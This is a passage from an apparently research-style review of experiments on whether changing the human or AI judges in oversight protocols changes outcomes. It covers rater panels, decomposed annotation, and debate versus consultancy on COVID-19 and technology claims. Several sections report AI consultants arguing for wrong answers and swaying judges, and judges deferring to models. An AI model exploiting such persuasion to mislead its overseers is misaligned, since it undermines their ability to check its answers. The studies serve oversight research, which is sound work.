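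They then gave the models survey questions on subjects such as religion and the environment, and compared each model's probabilities for the answer options with how people in each country had answered. All the scores fell between 0.70 and 0.75, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. All four models matched American and British opinion best, at about 0.74, and Chilean and Mexican opinion less well.

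To look for an effect of the raters, the researchers took each model's match with its own country and subtracted its average match with the other three. The difference was +0.022 for the American model, +0.021 for the British, −0.016 for the Mexican and −0.033 for the Chilean, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

Even those small numbers probably have little to do with the raters. If four identical models matched American and British opinion at 0.74, Mexican at 0.72 and Chilean at 0.70, they would get +0.02, +0.02, about −0.01 and about −0.03 on this measure. Comparing different models on the same country is more informative. On Chilean opinion, the British model matched slightly better than the Chilean model did, by 0.0024.

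The raters' countries only slightly affected the models' writing. The American model used more colons and the British one more question marks, but a classifier built to tell their texts apart was right only about 53% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Raters' wider opinions may still influence a model despite this null result. The model was tiny, 600 pairs may be too few, and neutral conversations may reveal little about anyone's views on religion. The Chilean and Mexican comparisons also used fewer survey questions than the others. The experiment is consistent with Ali and colleagues' finding that changing the raters had no detectable effect outside the quality they had rated, but both tests could have missed a small effect.

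The comparison also varied more than the overseers. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Bartolo and colleagues collected 8,011 live conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models, so people in different countries probably discussed different topics and received different answers. If the four models had differed clearly, the topics could have been the cause. Ali and colleagues avoided most of this problem by drawing everyone's responses from one pool.

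### Changing who writes the principles

People can also influence a model without rating its answers. In *Constitutional AI*, a training method introduced by the AI company Anthropic, developers write principles and a model uses them to judge answers. Ali and colleagues criticise this approach because it bypasses human disagreement by fixing the principles in advance. *Collective Constitutional AI* kept the training method but changed who wrote the principles. Members of the American public proposed and voted on them, and the project compared a model trained on their principles with one trained on principles Anthropic had written.

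This is close to swapping the people who write the manual in Saunders's version of amplification. The writers never see the answers their principles will be used to judge, so their influence depends on how the judging model interprets the text. If a principle says a medical adviser should be honest but kind, the public may have meant that it should tell the patient the truth now, while the judging model may choose an answer that gently delays it.

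The comparison also changes the procedure along with the writers, because the public's principles went through a vote and Anthropic's did not. A voting rule that keeps only statements with broad support will tend to remove the most contested ones, whoever proposes them. To separate the writers' effect from the procedure's, an experimenter could have a second group, such as Anthropic's employees or the public of another country, propose and vote on principles in the same way, and then train a model on the results.

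## Does breaking a judgment into parts weaken the influence of the person judging?

If the bandwidth argument about amplification is right, swapping overseers will matter less as their questions get narrower, because an overseer's values have less influence on the answer to a narrow question.

The opposing hypothesis is that the system's values then come from whoever chooses the questions and decides how much each answer counts. Suppose overseers answer three questions about the patient with the uncertain scan, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher scores favour telling her now. They give 3 for how reliable the finding is, 9 for how much she wants news and 4 for how well she would cope with a false alarm. The average is 5.3, so a system that acts on anything above 5 recommends telling her. If the designer counts reliability twice, the average drops to 4.75 and the system recommends waiting,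 although no overseer has changed an answer.

Both hypotheses assume that people with different values will answer a narrow question similarly. The evidence suggests that whether they do depends heavily on the question.

### Splitting the answers but not the verdict

In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested an interface that breaks up long chatbot answers before people compare them. GPT-4 splits each sentence into claims that each carry one piece of information, mostly in the original words. Another model scores how relevant each claim is to the user's question, and the interface shows less relevant claims in lighter grey. Lines with keyword labels connect similar claims in the two answers. Raters can sort the claims by relevance and can still read the full answers.

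The researchers recruited 160 native English speakers through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person chose the more helpful of two answers ten times, five with DxHF and five with a plain side-by-side interface modelled on ChatGPT's. The comparisons came from a dataset of human preferences published by Anthropic. People's choices matched the dataset's labels 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it, a gain of 4.7 percentage points. They took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF. When the researchers left out people who reported complete certainty, the gain rose to 6.4 percentage points.

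Shi and colleagues call this an improvement in accuracy, but matching the labels shows agreement with the preferences of an earlier panel. They also observe that DxHF made choices less variable and brought them closer to the consensus. This could be because people read more carefully or because DxHF drew everyone's attention to the same claims. One participant described the plain interface as "all my own personal interpretation", whereas DxHF highlighted information to take into account.

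A language model chooses those highlights, and the researchers acknowledge that it could introduce its own bias. In a smaller test with 36 people, agreement with the labels was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without the links and about 63% without the highlights. Each figure rests on only 108 comparisons, so the differences could easily be chance. If they are real, the highlights are the most useful part of DxHF, but because they show people what is relevant, they could also most easily introduce someone else's values.

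The study can't show whether DxHF narrows the gap between groups with different values. The researchers asked participants for their age and gender but don't report any differences between kinds of rater. DxHF also leaves the judgment itself whole, because each rater reads the claims, weighs them however they like, and gives a single verdict.

In a simulation, a language model scored each claim in a text separately, and a formula added up the scores. This worked better than scoring the whole text when the simulated raters chose almost at random, but the benefit levelled off as they became more consistent. The researchers attribute this to the formula treating every claim as equally important. A person can adjust for importance while reading, whereas someone has to set the weights in a formula.

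### Replacing one label with ten

Hate speech datasets often rely on one yes-or-no question. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) instead asked ten questions in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*. The questions included whether a comment insults a group, dehumanises it or calls for violence against it, and a general question about whether the comment is hate speech. More than 11,000 US-based workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit.

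To combine the answers, the researchers used a *many-facet Rasch model*. Examiners use such models to separate how good an essay is from how strictly a particular person marks. Here the model is

$$\log\frac{p_{nijk}}{p_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k.$$

The left side is the log odds that rater $j$ gives comment $n$ the rating $k$ on item $i$, rather than the rating one step lower. The terms on the right are:

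- $\theta_n$, how hateful the comment is
- $\delta_i$, the difficulty of the item, which is high for the genocide question because few comments go that far
- $\alpha_j$, the severity of the rater
- $\tau_k$, the difficulty of reaching rating $k$ from the one below

Despite the name, a rater with high severity is *less* likely to give a high hate rating.

If the terms other than severity cancel out, a rater with a severity of 0 picks the higher of two neighbouring ratings half the time, and a rater with a severity of 1 picks it 27% of the time. If those terms instead add up to −4, as they might when raters answer the genocide question about a merely rude comment, the same two raters pick the higher rating 1.8% and 0.7% of the time. The same difference in severity now has little effect on their answers. When everyone agrees on a narrow question, it may be because the answer was obvious for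 those comments, and the same question could still divide people on harder cases.

Estimating severity requires distinguishing a lenient rater from one who happened to receive mild comments. Kennedy and colleagues therefore gave every rater 20 ordinary comments and six from a shared reference set, and sent each ordinary comment to four people. The overlaps linked all the raters into one network. The severity estimates had a reliability of 94%, so nearly all the spread in them reflected real differences between raters. Ten narrower questions still left people plenty of room to differ. But because everyone answered all ten, the study doesn't show whether they would have differed more if they had given only an overall verdict.

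Kennedy and colleagues argue that raters don't need to agree as long as each is consistent, because the model can adjust for how strict each rater is. If one panel is uniformly stricter than another, swapping them leaves the ranking of the comments unchanged. The designers have decided that this difference in strictness between overseers should not affect the result.

The scale's designers also decided what should count. They based the scale, which runs from supportive speech to calls for genocide, on academic writing, American hate crime law and internet companies' moderation policies. A Rasch model gives a step up on any question the same weight. Half of the ten questions are about tone or attitude, such as insult and respect, and only two are about physical harm. A designer who thought threats matter far more than insults could have written different questions and ranked the same comments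 differently.

### Which narrow questions divide people?

*Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) uses the same data to study how raters' identities relate to their ratings. It begins with two comments that more than 50 people had rated, one of which was a crude insult aimed at a Black woman. Black raters found the insult more disrespectful, insulting, humiliating and hateful than white raters did, although some of these differences were significant only at a loose threshold ($p < 0.1$). The two groups gave it similar ratings for violence.

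The other comment claimed that men need to be funny to attract women, while women don't need to be funny at all. Women found it more disrespectful, insulting and humiliating than men did, but the two groups generally agreed that it was neither violent nor hate speech. The overall label hid this difference, so a model trained on that label would learn nothing about it. But a score that combined all ten answers, including those to the narrower questions, would depend partly on how many women were on the panel.

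Two comments are too few to establish a pattern, but Sachdeva and colleagues also report how much raters agreed on nine of the questions across comments about Black or white people.

| Question about the comment | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---:|
| Does it call for killing a large group? | 0.66 |
| Does it call for violence? | 0.63 |
| Is it hate speech, by a stated definition? | 0.54 |
| Does it present the group as inferior or superior? | 0.44 |
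| How positive or negative is it? | 0.38 |
| Is it respectful? | 0.38 |
| Does it dehumanise the group? | 0.37 |
| Is it insulting? | 0.36 |
| Does it attack or defend the group? | 0.35 |

The general question about hate speech ranks third for agreement, but it should be near the bottom if narrowness alone reduced disagreement. People agreed most about whether a comment calls for a particular act, which they can often tell from the text. They agreed much less about insult and respect, which depend on how they react to a remark. The comparison is rough because the hate speech question had fewer answer options than most of the others. Low agreement can also come from carelessness, not just from values.

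Most of the paper examines whether people rate comments differently depending on which group the comments target. The researchers estimated each person's severity separately for each target, using 4,276 Black and white raters who had rated comments about both groups. The typical Black rater's odds of giving a higher hate rating were 1.42 times as high when the target was Black as when the target was white. For the typical white rater, they were 0.97 times as high. Political ideology was also clearly related to how much a rater's severity differed between the two targets. In another model covering eight racial categories, white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters were all more sensitive to comments about their own group.

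Kennedy and colleagues adjust for each rater's severity with a single score. That score can't correct for a reaction that changes with the target, so this kind of overseer effect can remain after the adjustment. But none of the models lets the gap between groups vary from one question to another, so the only direct evidence about which questions are sensitive to identity comes from the two example comments.

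### The same people, asked differently

Showing overseers less is different from giving them less to decide. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, compared two ways of judging 720 items from Anthropic's preference data, each a conversation with two possible answers. In one format, annotators saw one answer at a time and scored it from 1 to 5 for quality. In the other, they saw both answers, chose one or neither, and said how much better their choice was. The same 33 people, recruited through a graduate computer science course, did both tasks at different times, and two of them judged each item.

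The researchers turned the single scores into preferences by checking which answer had scored higher. The design allows a rare comparison between the effect of changing the person judging and the effect of changing the question.

| What changed | Same preference | Opposite preference | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The person, when both scored single answers | 54% | 14% | 0.38 |
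| The person, when both compared pairs | 59% | 19% | 0.40 |
| The question, for the same person | 60% | 12% | 0.50 |

In the remaining cases, only one of the two judgments was "no preference". People agreed with themselves across formats somewhat more than they agreed with each other, but they still gave a different label 40% of the time. Some of that is probably ordinary inconsistency, which can't be separated from the effect of format because nobody repeated the task in the same format. Even so, the form of the question deserves as much attention as the choice of annotator, particularly since Ali and colleagues found that merging points on a rating scale changed the models trained on the ratings.

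Showing people one answer at a time did not make them agree more. Both formats asked about overall quality, and Dsouza and Kovatchev kept the instructions vague to encourage personal interpretations. An overseer with less to read can still be asked a broad question and answer it from their own values.

The format also affected which items people disagreed on. Only about a quarter of the items that caused strong disagreement in one format did so in the other. With two people per item, chance would produce some of this mismatch. If the rest is real, a developer who finds that changing the panel affects certain cases can't assume that it would affect the same cases under a different question.

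### When a rule turns the parts into a verdict

In both DxHF and the comparison of formats, the overseer still gives the final verdict. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) took that verdict away from the overseer in *Judging facts, judging norms*, so their experiment is closer to a decomposition protocol. They wrote four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

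Some participants answered a yes-or-no question about each feature without seeing the code, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. Other participants read the code and judged whether the meal, dog, outfit or comment broke it. The researchers used 2,000 pictures or texts for each code, and 20 people judged each item under each procedure.

The separate questions produced more violations for all four codes. The average difference was below eight percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two procedures gave significantly different results for 38% of the meals. People may not have known what the feature questions were for, so the researchers explained the purpose to another group of participants, for example by saying that the clothes should suit an office or school, but the gap remained.

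The rule for combining answers could explain part of the difference. If someone wrongly answers "yes" to each of three questions 10% of the time, and the errors are independent, applying the rule will produce a violation 27% of the time. But people who judged the whole case also reported 11 of the 12 prohibited features less often. They picked those features after giving their verdict, as reasons for it, so some may have decided that a dog should be allowed and then not called it large. Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that judging violations is "a holistic process that cannot be neatly decomposed" into finding facts and applying a rule.

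This supports the idea that values move from the judge to the designer. People who judged whole cases could be lenient about a borderline dog, but people who answered separate questions had no say in whether one "yes" was enough for a violation, because the researchers had decided that in advance. Models trained on the separate answers also found more violations than human judges did, so the extra strictness persisted through training. The experiment did not compare strict and lenient groups, so it doesn't show whether the separate questions narrowed the gap between them.

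Detailed instructions can have a similar effect without breaking the judgment into parts. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 people into three groups and had them label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Agreement beyond chance was 0.20 in the group asked for their personal feeling. In the two groups asked whether a tweet met the criteria for hate speech, it was 0.15 with only a short definition and 0.78 with detailed guidelines.

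All three groups gave one verdict per tweet, so the guidelines must have removed most of the disagreement. Röttger and colleagues say such guidelines encode one belief, which the dataset's creators have to choose. They see an advantage in this, because others can read and challenge the belief. Such guidelines resemble the manual in Saunders's version of amplification. The researchers did not test guidelines written by a second author, so the experiment shows that the raters' influence shrank but only suggests how much the author's grew.

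### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have given the same cases, once whole and once in parts, to two groups known to differ in their values. Even that experiment would not be enough to decide between the two hypotheses. If retired physicians and recent patients disagree about whole cases but agree when the cases are split into parts, their values might have lost their influence, or the values of the person who split the cases might now influence the judgments instead.

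To tell these possibilities apart, an experimenter would also have to vary who writes the questions and weights. Patients could write one set and physicians another, and both panels could answer both sets. If narrow questions leave less room for values, the final advice should be similar whoever wrote them. If the values have moved into the questions and weights, the advice from the two sets should differ in the way the panels' own judgments did. If the panels still disagree when they answer the same narrow questions, as Black and white raters did about insult, splitting the judgment has not removed their influence. All the versions would need equally detailed instructions, since guidelines alone can make people agree.

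The hate speech data could already answer part of this question. They include the raters' politics, race and gender, so researchers could measure the gap between liberals and conservatives on each of the ten questions, then recalculate the overall scores with different weights. But everyone who answered the general question about hate speech also answered the narrower ones, so the data can't show how they would have judged the comments if asked only the general question.

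## What have experiments found that vary human judges and the oversight protocol together?

Two studies of debate come close to the crossed design that is missing for decomposition. Each tested people with opposing beliefs under both debate and consultancy, so the results show how the gap between the groups changed with the protocol. A third study varied what judges saw but drew all its judges from one pool. The debate studies also tested AI models as judges, but the results below cover only the human judges. None of the three studies trained a model on the human judgments, so the scores describe the judges' answers, which a trained model might not reproduce.

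### Two groups judge claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* surveyed 650 people in the United States and kept 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges decided whether claims were true or false, for example that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. The researchers picked 121 claims that sounded plausible either way and that might tempt people to rely on their existing beliefs.

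Judges began each session by giving an answer and rating their confidence in it. In debate, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In consultancy, one copy argued for an answer chosen at random. Under both protocols, judges could question the advisers, and the advisers could cite accurate or misleading web pages, but the judges had to rely on the arguments alone. After the third round, the judges answered again. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each protocol, and the table shows how often the final answers were right.

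| Judges | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sceptical | 64.3% | 69.0% |
| Mainstream | 55.9% | 71.1% |

The overseer effect of replacing sceptical judges with mainstream ones is

$$\Delta_O(\text{consultancy}) = 55.9 - 64.3 = -8.4, \qquad \Delta_O(\text{debate}) = 71.1 - 69.0 = +2.1.$$

The interaction is therefore $2.1 - (-8.4) = 10.5$ points. Replacing consultancy with debate raised accuracy by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics.

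### Did debate make the groups equal?

The researchers write that debate "equalizes performance across belief groups", though elsewhere they say only that it may do so. Mainstream judges' odds of being right (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) were 0.70 times the sceptics' under consultancy and 1.10 times under debate. The researchers' model puts the ratio of these two figures, which measures the interaction, at 1.55 (95% interval 0.87 to 2.74, $p = 0.13$). A ratio of 1 would mean that the protocol made no difference to the gap between the groups. The estimate leans towards an interaction, but the data are also compatible with none.

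The researchers also found that debate beat consultancy significantly among mainstream judges ($p < 0.01$) but not among sceptics ($p = 0.2$). These two results do not prove that the protocol affects the groups differently, because two effects can fall on opposite sides of a significance threshold without differing significantly from each other. The interaction test compares the two effects directly.

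It is also uncertain whether sceptics and mainstream judges are equally accurate under debate, because the ratio of 1.10 has an interval from 0.71 to 1.71. If sceptics are right 69% of the time, mainstream judges could be right from about 61% to 79% of the time. At 61%, the gap between the two groups would be almost as large as it is under consultancy.

The judges' first answers also cast doubt on the description "equalizes". In the debate sessions, mainstream judges were only 2.2 points ahead of the sceptics before hearing from an adviser. Debate then raised both groups by about 7 points and left the gap unchanged. Consultancy changed the gap. Mainstream judges started those sessions 4.1 points ahead, then lost 7.5 points while the sceptics gained 5.

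#### Why consultancy hurt mainstream judges

Most of the difference arose when the consultant argued for a wrong answer. In those sessions, mainstream judges ended up agreeing with the consultant 71% of the time and sceptics 53%. When the consultant was right, mainstream judges ended up agreeing 86% of the time and sceptics 82%. People who distrust official accounts of the pandemic may also be slower to believe a confident AI system. That is a guess, because the researchers asked about experience with AI tools rather than trust in them.

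Chance accounted for a little of the 8.4-point gap. Mainstream judges happened to face a wrong consultant in 52% of their sessions and sceptics in 50%. If each group had faced right and wrong consultants equally often, the gap would have been about 7 points.

If this reading is correct, the overseer effect under consultancy has little to do with what the judges believed about COVID-19. The researchers recruited judges who differed in those beliefs, but another trait that correlates with the beliefs may have produced the result. The same could happen with retired physicians and recent patients, who differ not only in their views on disclosure but also in age and in how used they are to questioning medical advice.

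#### Order, selection and repeated sessions

All 68 judges did consultancy first, and the researchers then invited back 51 of them for debate, choosing people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful, which could account for part of debate's overall lead of 70.1% to 60.0%. Their first answers, given before they read any arguments, were only 1.8 points more accurate than in the consultancy phase, so they didn't know much more about the subject. But this doesn't rule out an advantage from careful reading, which would help only after that point. Comparing the same 51 people under both protocols would remove the effect of selection, though not of practice.

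The number of sessions also makes the study look larger than it is. Each judge completed an average of 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates, so the comparison between belief groups involves only 34 people per group, and fewer for debate. The study's model, as specified, allows for some judges being more accurate overall, but not for some being especially easy for a lone consultant to persuade, the kind of difference that seems to matter here. A few very persuadable people in the mainstream group could have produced much of the interaction, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval.

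The model also has no term for individual claims, although each came up about seven times on average. The researchers used GPT-4o to match claims to the survey questions that judges had answered, so one group may have judged harder claims than the other.

### A larger study with one session per person

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave each participant only one debate or consultancy. They tested each of five protocols with two kinds of prior belief, planned the sample size around the interaction between protocol and belief, and analysed judgments from 507 people.

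The questions were about scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as exascale computing or the 3D printing of organs. Participants first chose between two general statements, for instance that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably reach the speed of sound. Carro and colleagues call those who chose the true statement "grounded" and those who chose the false one "erroneous". All participants then answered a narrower question, such as whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded research into them before losing interest. The false general statement makes the false narrow answer more tempting, and across the human experiments people's general and narrow answers matched about 67% of the time.

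Participants then either read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy that argued for one answer. Afterwards, they answered again. In one variant of debate, the final question was about a related subtopic, to test whether a correction would carry over. In two other variants, participants discussed the debate after reading it, either with a few others or with two AI models.

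Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a significant increase after correction for multiple tests ($p = 0.028$). Under consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

The difference between the protocols is less certain than it looks from those figures, because the debate group scored ten points lower before anyone had seen an adviser. The final scores are 8.9 points apart, and a simple test on the published figures gives $p \approx 0.24$. If all 92 people in the debate condition had guessed, they would have scored at least 57.6% about 9% of the time. The direction in which people changed their minds is better evidence for debate. In debate, 19 people went from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong, compared with 16 and 18 in consultancy.

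#### Results by prior belief

A table in the paper's appendix shows the percentage of right answers for each belief group before the protocol and at the end of it.

| Protocol | Grounded judges | Erroneous judges | Final gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Consultancy | 60.4 → 58.3 | 37.5 → 34.4 | 24 |
| Debate | 61.7 → 70.2 | 20.0 → 44.4 | 26 |
| Debate, related question | 73.2 → 70.7 | 31.3 → 47.9 | 23 |
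| Debate, then human discussion | 66.2 → 71.4 | 30.0 → 48.0 | 23 |
| Debate, then discussion with AI | 64.9 → 70.2 | 33.3 → 41.7 | 29 |

Judges with erroneous beliefs improved more than judges with grounded beliefs in every version of debate. However, they had more room to improve, and none of the changes within a belief group was statistically significant after correction.

Carro and colleagues planned their sample to detect an interaction between protocol and prior belief, but neither their main results nor their appendix on human judges reports a test of it. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the gap in final accuracy between grounded and erroneous judges about 2 points higher under debate than under consultancy, with an approximate 95% interval from −27 to +31. If we instead measure each group's change from its starting score, the interaction is −17 points, with an interval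 from about −52 to +18. Debate narrowed the gap from 42 points to 26, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, moving it from 23 to 24.

The two estimates differ because the judges' starting accuracy differed. Erroneous judges were right 20% of the time before debate and 37.5% before consultancy. This difference may be due to chance, but Carro and colleagues recruited judges separately for each protocol and paid them different rates, so the groups may also have differed in other ways. Neither estimate is precise enough to show whether debate makes the choice of judges matter more, less or about the same.

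An analysis of variance on the ten final scores, treated as exact, attributes 86% of the variation to the overseer, 13% to the protocol and less than 1% to their interaction. But Carro and colleagues sorted people by whether they believed a statement that points towards the right answer, which built a large gap into the comparison. The mainstream and sceptical judges in the COVID-19 study differed in their general outlook on the pandemic, which hardly predicted how many claims they would get right. The overseer effect under debate is 26 points in one study and 2 in the other, mainly because the studies divided judges by very different kinds of belief. Both figures are local in Lewontin's sense, meaning that they hold only for the judges and protocols tested.

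#### Voting made the choice of judges matter more

Carro and colleagues also tested two rules for combining judgments without collecting new data. They put people who had read the same debate into artificial groups of three and took either a majority vote or a vote weighted by confidence. With majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With weighted voting, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final accuracy of any protocol with human judges.

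The gap between belief groups was also largest here. Under weighted voting, groups with a grounded majority were right 86% of the time and groups with an erroneous majority 44%, a difference of 42 points. Among the individual judges these groups were drawn from, grounded judges were right 70% of the time after the debate and erroneous judges 44%, a difference of 26 points.

Voting exaggerates whichever way most members lean, as it does in majority votes on fragments of a case. A developer who chose weighted voting for its average accuracy would therefore need to choose the voters more carefully.

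Real discussion did not help in the same way. After people discussed the debate with one another, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. Discussion also did not bring the belief groups noticeably closer.

### When judges already trust the system

Judges can also bring beliefs about the adviser. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that an AI system was usually but not always right, then tested whether simple protocols helped them notice its mistakes. Judges of a real system would probably expect something similar, because there is little reason to pay people to check a system that seems useless.

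In the first of two experiments, 192 people each answered four two-option questions about medicine, contract law, evidence law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave their best guess, chatted with GPT-3.5 and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's answer was right on exactly three of the four. A random half of the participants first read arguments that a model had written for both answers, which is close to a one-round debate.

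Participants who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time, and the others 69%. Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer, and Recchia and colleagues found no significant overall benefit from the arguments. Reading both sides did make people defer less to the model. The average shift towards the model's answer would have taken someone who began undecided to 83% confidence in it without the arguments and 74% with them. People who had seen both arguments were also more accurate when the model was wrong ($p < 0.001$), although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

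Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations after which people were right despite the model's wrong answer. In 20 of them, the model had given the correct answer during the chat. In 40, people had noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several questions, or both. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions may stop working with systems that contradict themselves less.

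The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. All of them saw GPT-4's answers, which were again right 75% of the time, and half also received a GPT-4 list of points to check. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Online research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when they were wrong.

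Recchia and colleagues varied the protocol within one pool of people, so their study can't measure the effect of changing the overseers. It does show how much the value of trusting an adviser depends on how often the adviser is right. Someone who always deferred to the adviser would score 75% in their experiments but only 50% in the consultancy sessions on COVID-19, where the adviser was wrong about half the time.

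The consultant's error rate, which the experimenter chooses, could even reverse the overseer effect in the COVID-19 sessions. Mainstream judges followed the consultant more often than sceptics did, whether it was right or wrong. If it had been right 75% of the time and judges had followed it at the same rates, mainstream judges would have scored about 72% and sceptics 73%. If it had been right more than about 81% of the time, mainstream judges would have scored higher than sceptics. These figures are only illustrative, because people might trust a more reliable consultant more.

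### Swapping beliefs and swapping values

The two debate studies used *belief swaps*, in which one group of judges replaces another that holds different factual beliefs. In a *value swap*, the new judges want different things or weigh them differently. For example, doctors who disagree about how often an uncertain scan finding is harmless have different beliefs. Retired physicians and recent patients might agree on that figure but disagree about whether a month of needless fear is worse than not being told.

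In a belief swap, researchers can use an answer key to tell whether a change is an improvement. During Carro and colleagues' debates, the gap between grounded and erroneous judges narrowed while both groups became more accurate, so the narrowing was an improvement in that sample. If both groups had instead moved together towards the false answers, researchers could have detected that from the key too.

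A value swap has no such check. If patients favour disclosure in 80% of cases and physicians in 40%, and both panels favour it in 60% after a debate, the gap has closed. It would also have closed if both had ended at 80% or at 40%, and the scores don't show which outcome is best. The panels might have converged because they heard a consideration that each had overlooked, because one debater was more eloquent, or because people grew tired of defending an unpopular view. Lasting disagreement would not show that the debate had failed either.

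Carro and colleagues leave out subjective questions for a similar reason. They note that debate might shift people's opinions on such questions without improving their judgment, and that studying this, which they plan to do separately, would require other measures, such as bias and fairness.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to how much two groups agree, even on factual questions. If two groups each judge 100 true-or-false claims and each get 70 right, they might be wrong about the same 30 and agree on everything, or wrong about different sets of 30 with no overlap and disagree on 60. Mainstream and sceptical judges scored similarly under debate, which fits either pattern. To find the overseer effect on verdicts, someone would have to compare how often each group called each claim true, and could do so with the researchers' published data.

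The results still bear somewhat on values, because disputes about values often contain disputes about facts. A retired physician might oppose early disclosure because he thinks most patients regret hearing uncertain news. If a debate persuades him that few do, he may change his advice without changing what he cares about. An experimenter could ask each panel for both its factual estimate and its verdict, before and after the debate. If the verdicts converge only as far as the new estimates would explain, the debate has probably corrected beliefs. If they converge while the estimates don't change, either the debate has changed how the judges weigh the facts or the judges have deferred to the better speaker.

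Experimenters can also measure how easily a consultant sways a panel, even if they don't know the right answer. Half of each panel could hear a consultant argue for telling the patient, and the other half could hear one argue for waiting. If changing the consultant's side shifts the disclosure rate by 50 percentage points, while replacing the physicians with patients shifts it by 10, the verdicts depend more on the consultant's assigned side than on who is judging.

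## What happens when the overseers being swapped are AI models?

The debate studies with human judges could estimate the interaction between overseers and protocol only to within tens of percentage points, partly because people are expensive to recruit. AI judges are cheap enough that an experimenter can test every combination of overseer and protocol many times. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by language models.

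AI judges also allow tighter control. An experimenter can give two judges the same transcript and instructions that differ by only one sentence. The same model can judge under consultancy and then under debate without gaining practice, because it keeps no memory between sessions. This control makes AI swaps good for isolating causes, but it doesn't show that people would respond the same way.

### The same belief in different models

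Carro and colleagues asked AI judges the same kind of questions about little-known technologies that they had asked their human participants. They gave each judge a true ("grounded") or false ("erroneous") general belief about the topic in its *system prompt*, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. The table shows the percentage of right answers Claude Sonnet 4 gave as the judge before and after a consultancy or debate.

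| Protocol | Grounded judges | Erroneous judges | Final gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Consultancy | 92 → 75 | 11 → 21 | 54 |
| Debate | 91.4 → 93.4 | 13.1 → 8.1 | 85 |

Averaged over both beliefs, accuracy changed little, going from 52.3% to 50.8% under debate and from 51.5% to 48% under consultancy. But debate moved the judges further towards the beliefs in their prompts, while consultancy moved both groups towards the middle.

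The final gap is 31 points larger under debate than under consultancy. The percentages suggest about 200 judgments per belief for debate and 100 for consultancy. If so, and if the judgments were independent, the 95% interval for this difference runs from about 19 to 44 points. The corresponding estimate for the human judges was too imprecise to show which protocol had the larger gap.

Consultancy brought the two groups closer without making them better judges overall. The consultant argued for the right answer half the time, so a judge that always followed it would score 50% whatever its prompt contained. Judges that followed it only some of the time would produce figures close to those in the table. If grounded judges kept their own answer 60% of the time and otherwise took the consultant's, their accuracy would fall from 92% to about 75%. If erroneous judges kept their own answer 75% of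 the time, their accuracy would rise from 11% to about 21%.

Other models responded differently to the same belief prompts. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, debate lowered the accuracy of erroneous judges from 16.7% to 5.6%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it raised their accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%. Grounded judges improved in both cases. Assuming equal numbers of grounded and erroneous judgments, debate widened the accuracy gap between the two groups by about 24 points for GPT-5.2 and narrowed it by about 14 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Whether debate appears to reduce the influence of prior beliefs therefore depends on which of these models is the judge.

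How an experimenter installs the belief matters too. With three small open models, Carro and colleagues also tried *persona capping*, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs. Both groups of judges lost accuracy during debate without capping, but with it the loss came mostly from grounded judges.

These prompted false beliefs differ from human ones because the model had to override facts that a person with the same belief usually lacks. Without a belief prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 answered about 85% of the questions correctly before any debate, so its training had probably covered the relevant facts. With a false belief in the prompt, it scored 13%. The prompt also told judges to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of the results may reflect how a model balances those two instructions.

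Before debate, prompting also produced a larger gap between grounded and erroneous judges with Claude Sonnet 4 (78 points) than there was among the human participants (42 points).

### Replacing one judge on a panel

Carro and colleagues put AI judges on panels of three or seven. For each debate, they built two panels that differed in one judge's belief, which was enough to turn a grounded majority into an erroneous one. The other judges kept their beliefs and their places in the order of presentation. Such an exact swap would be hard to make in a human group, because replacing one person also changes how the others talk.

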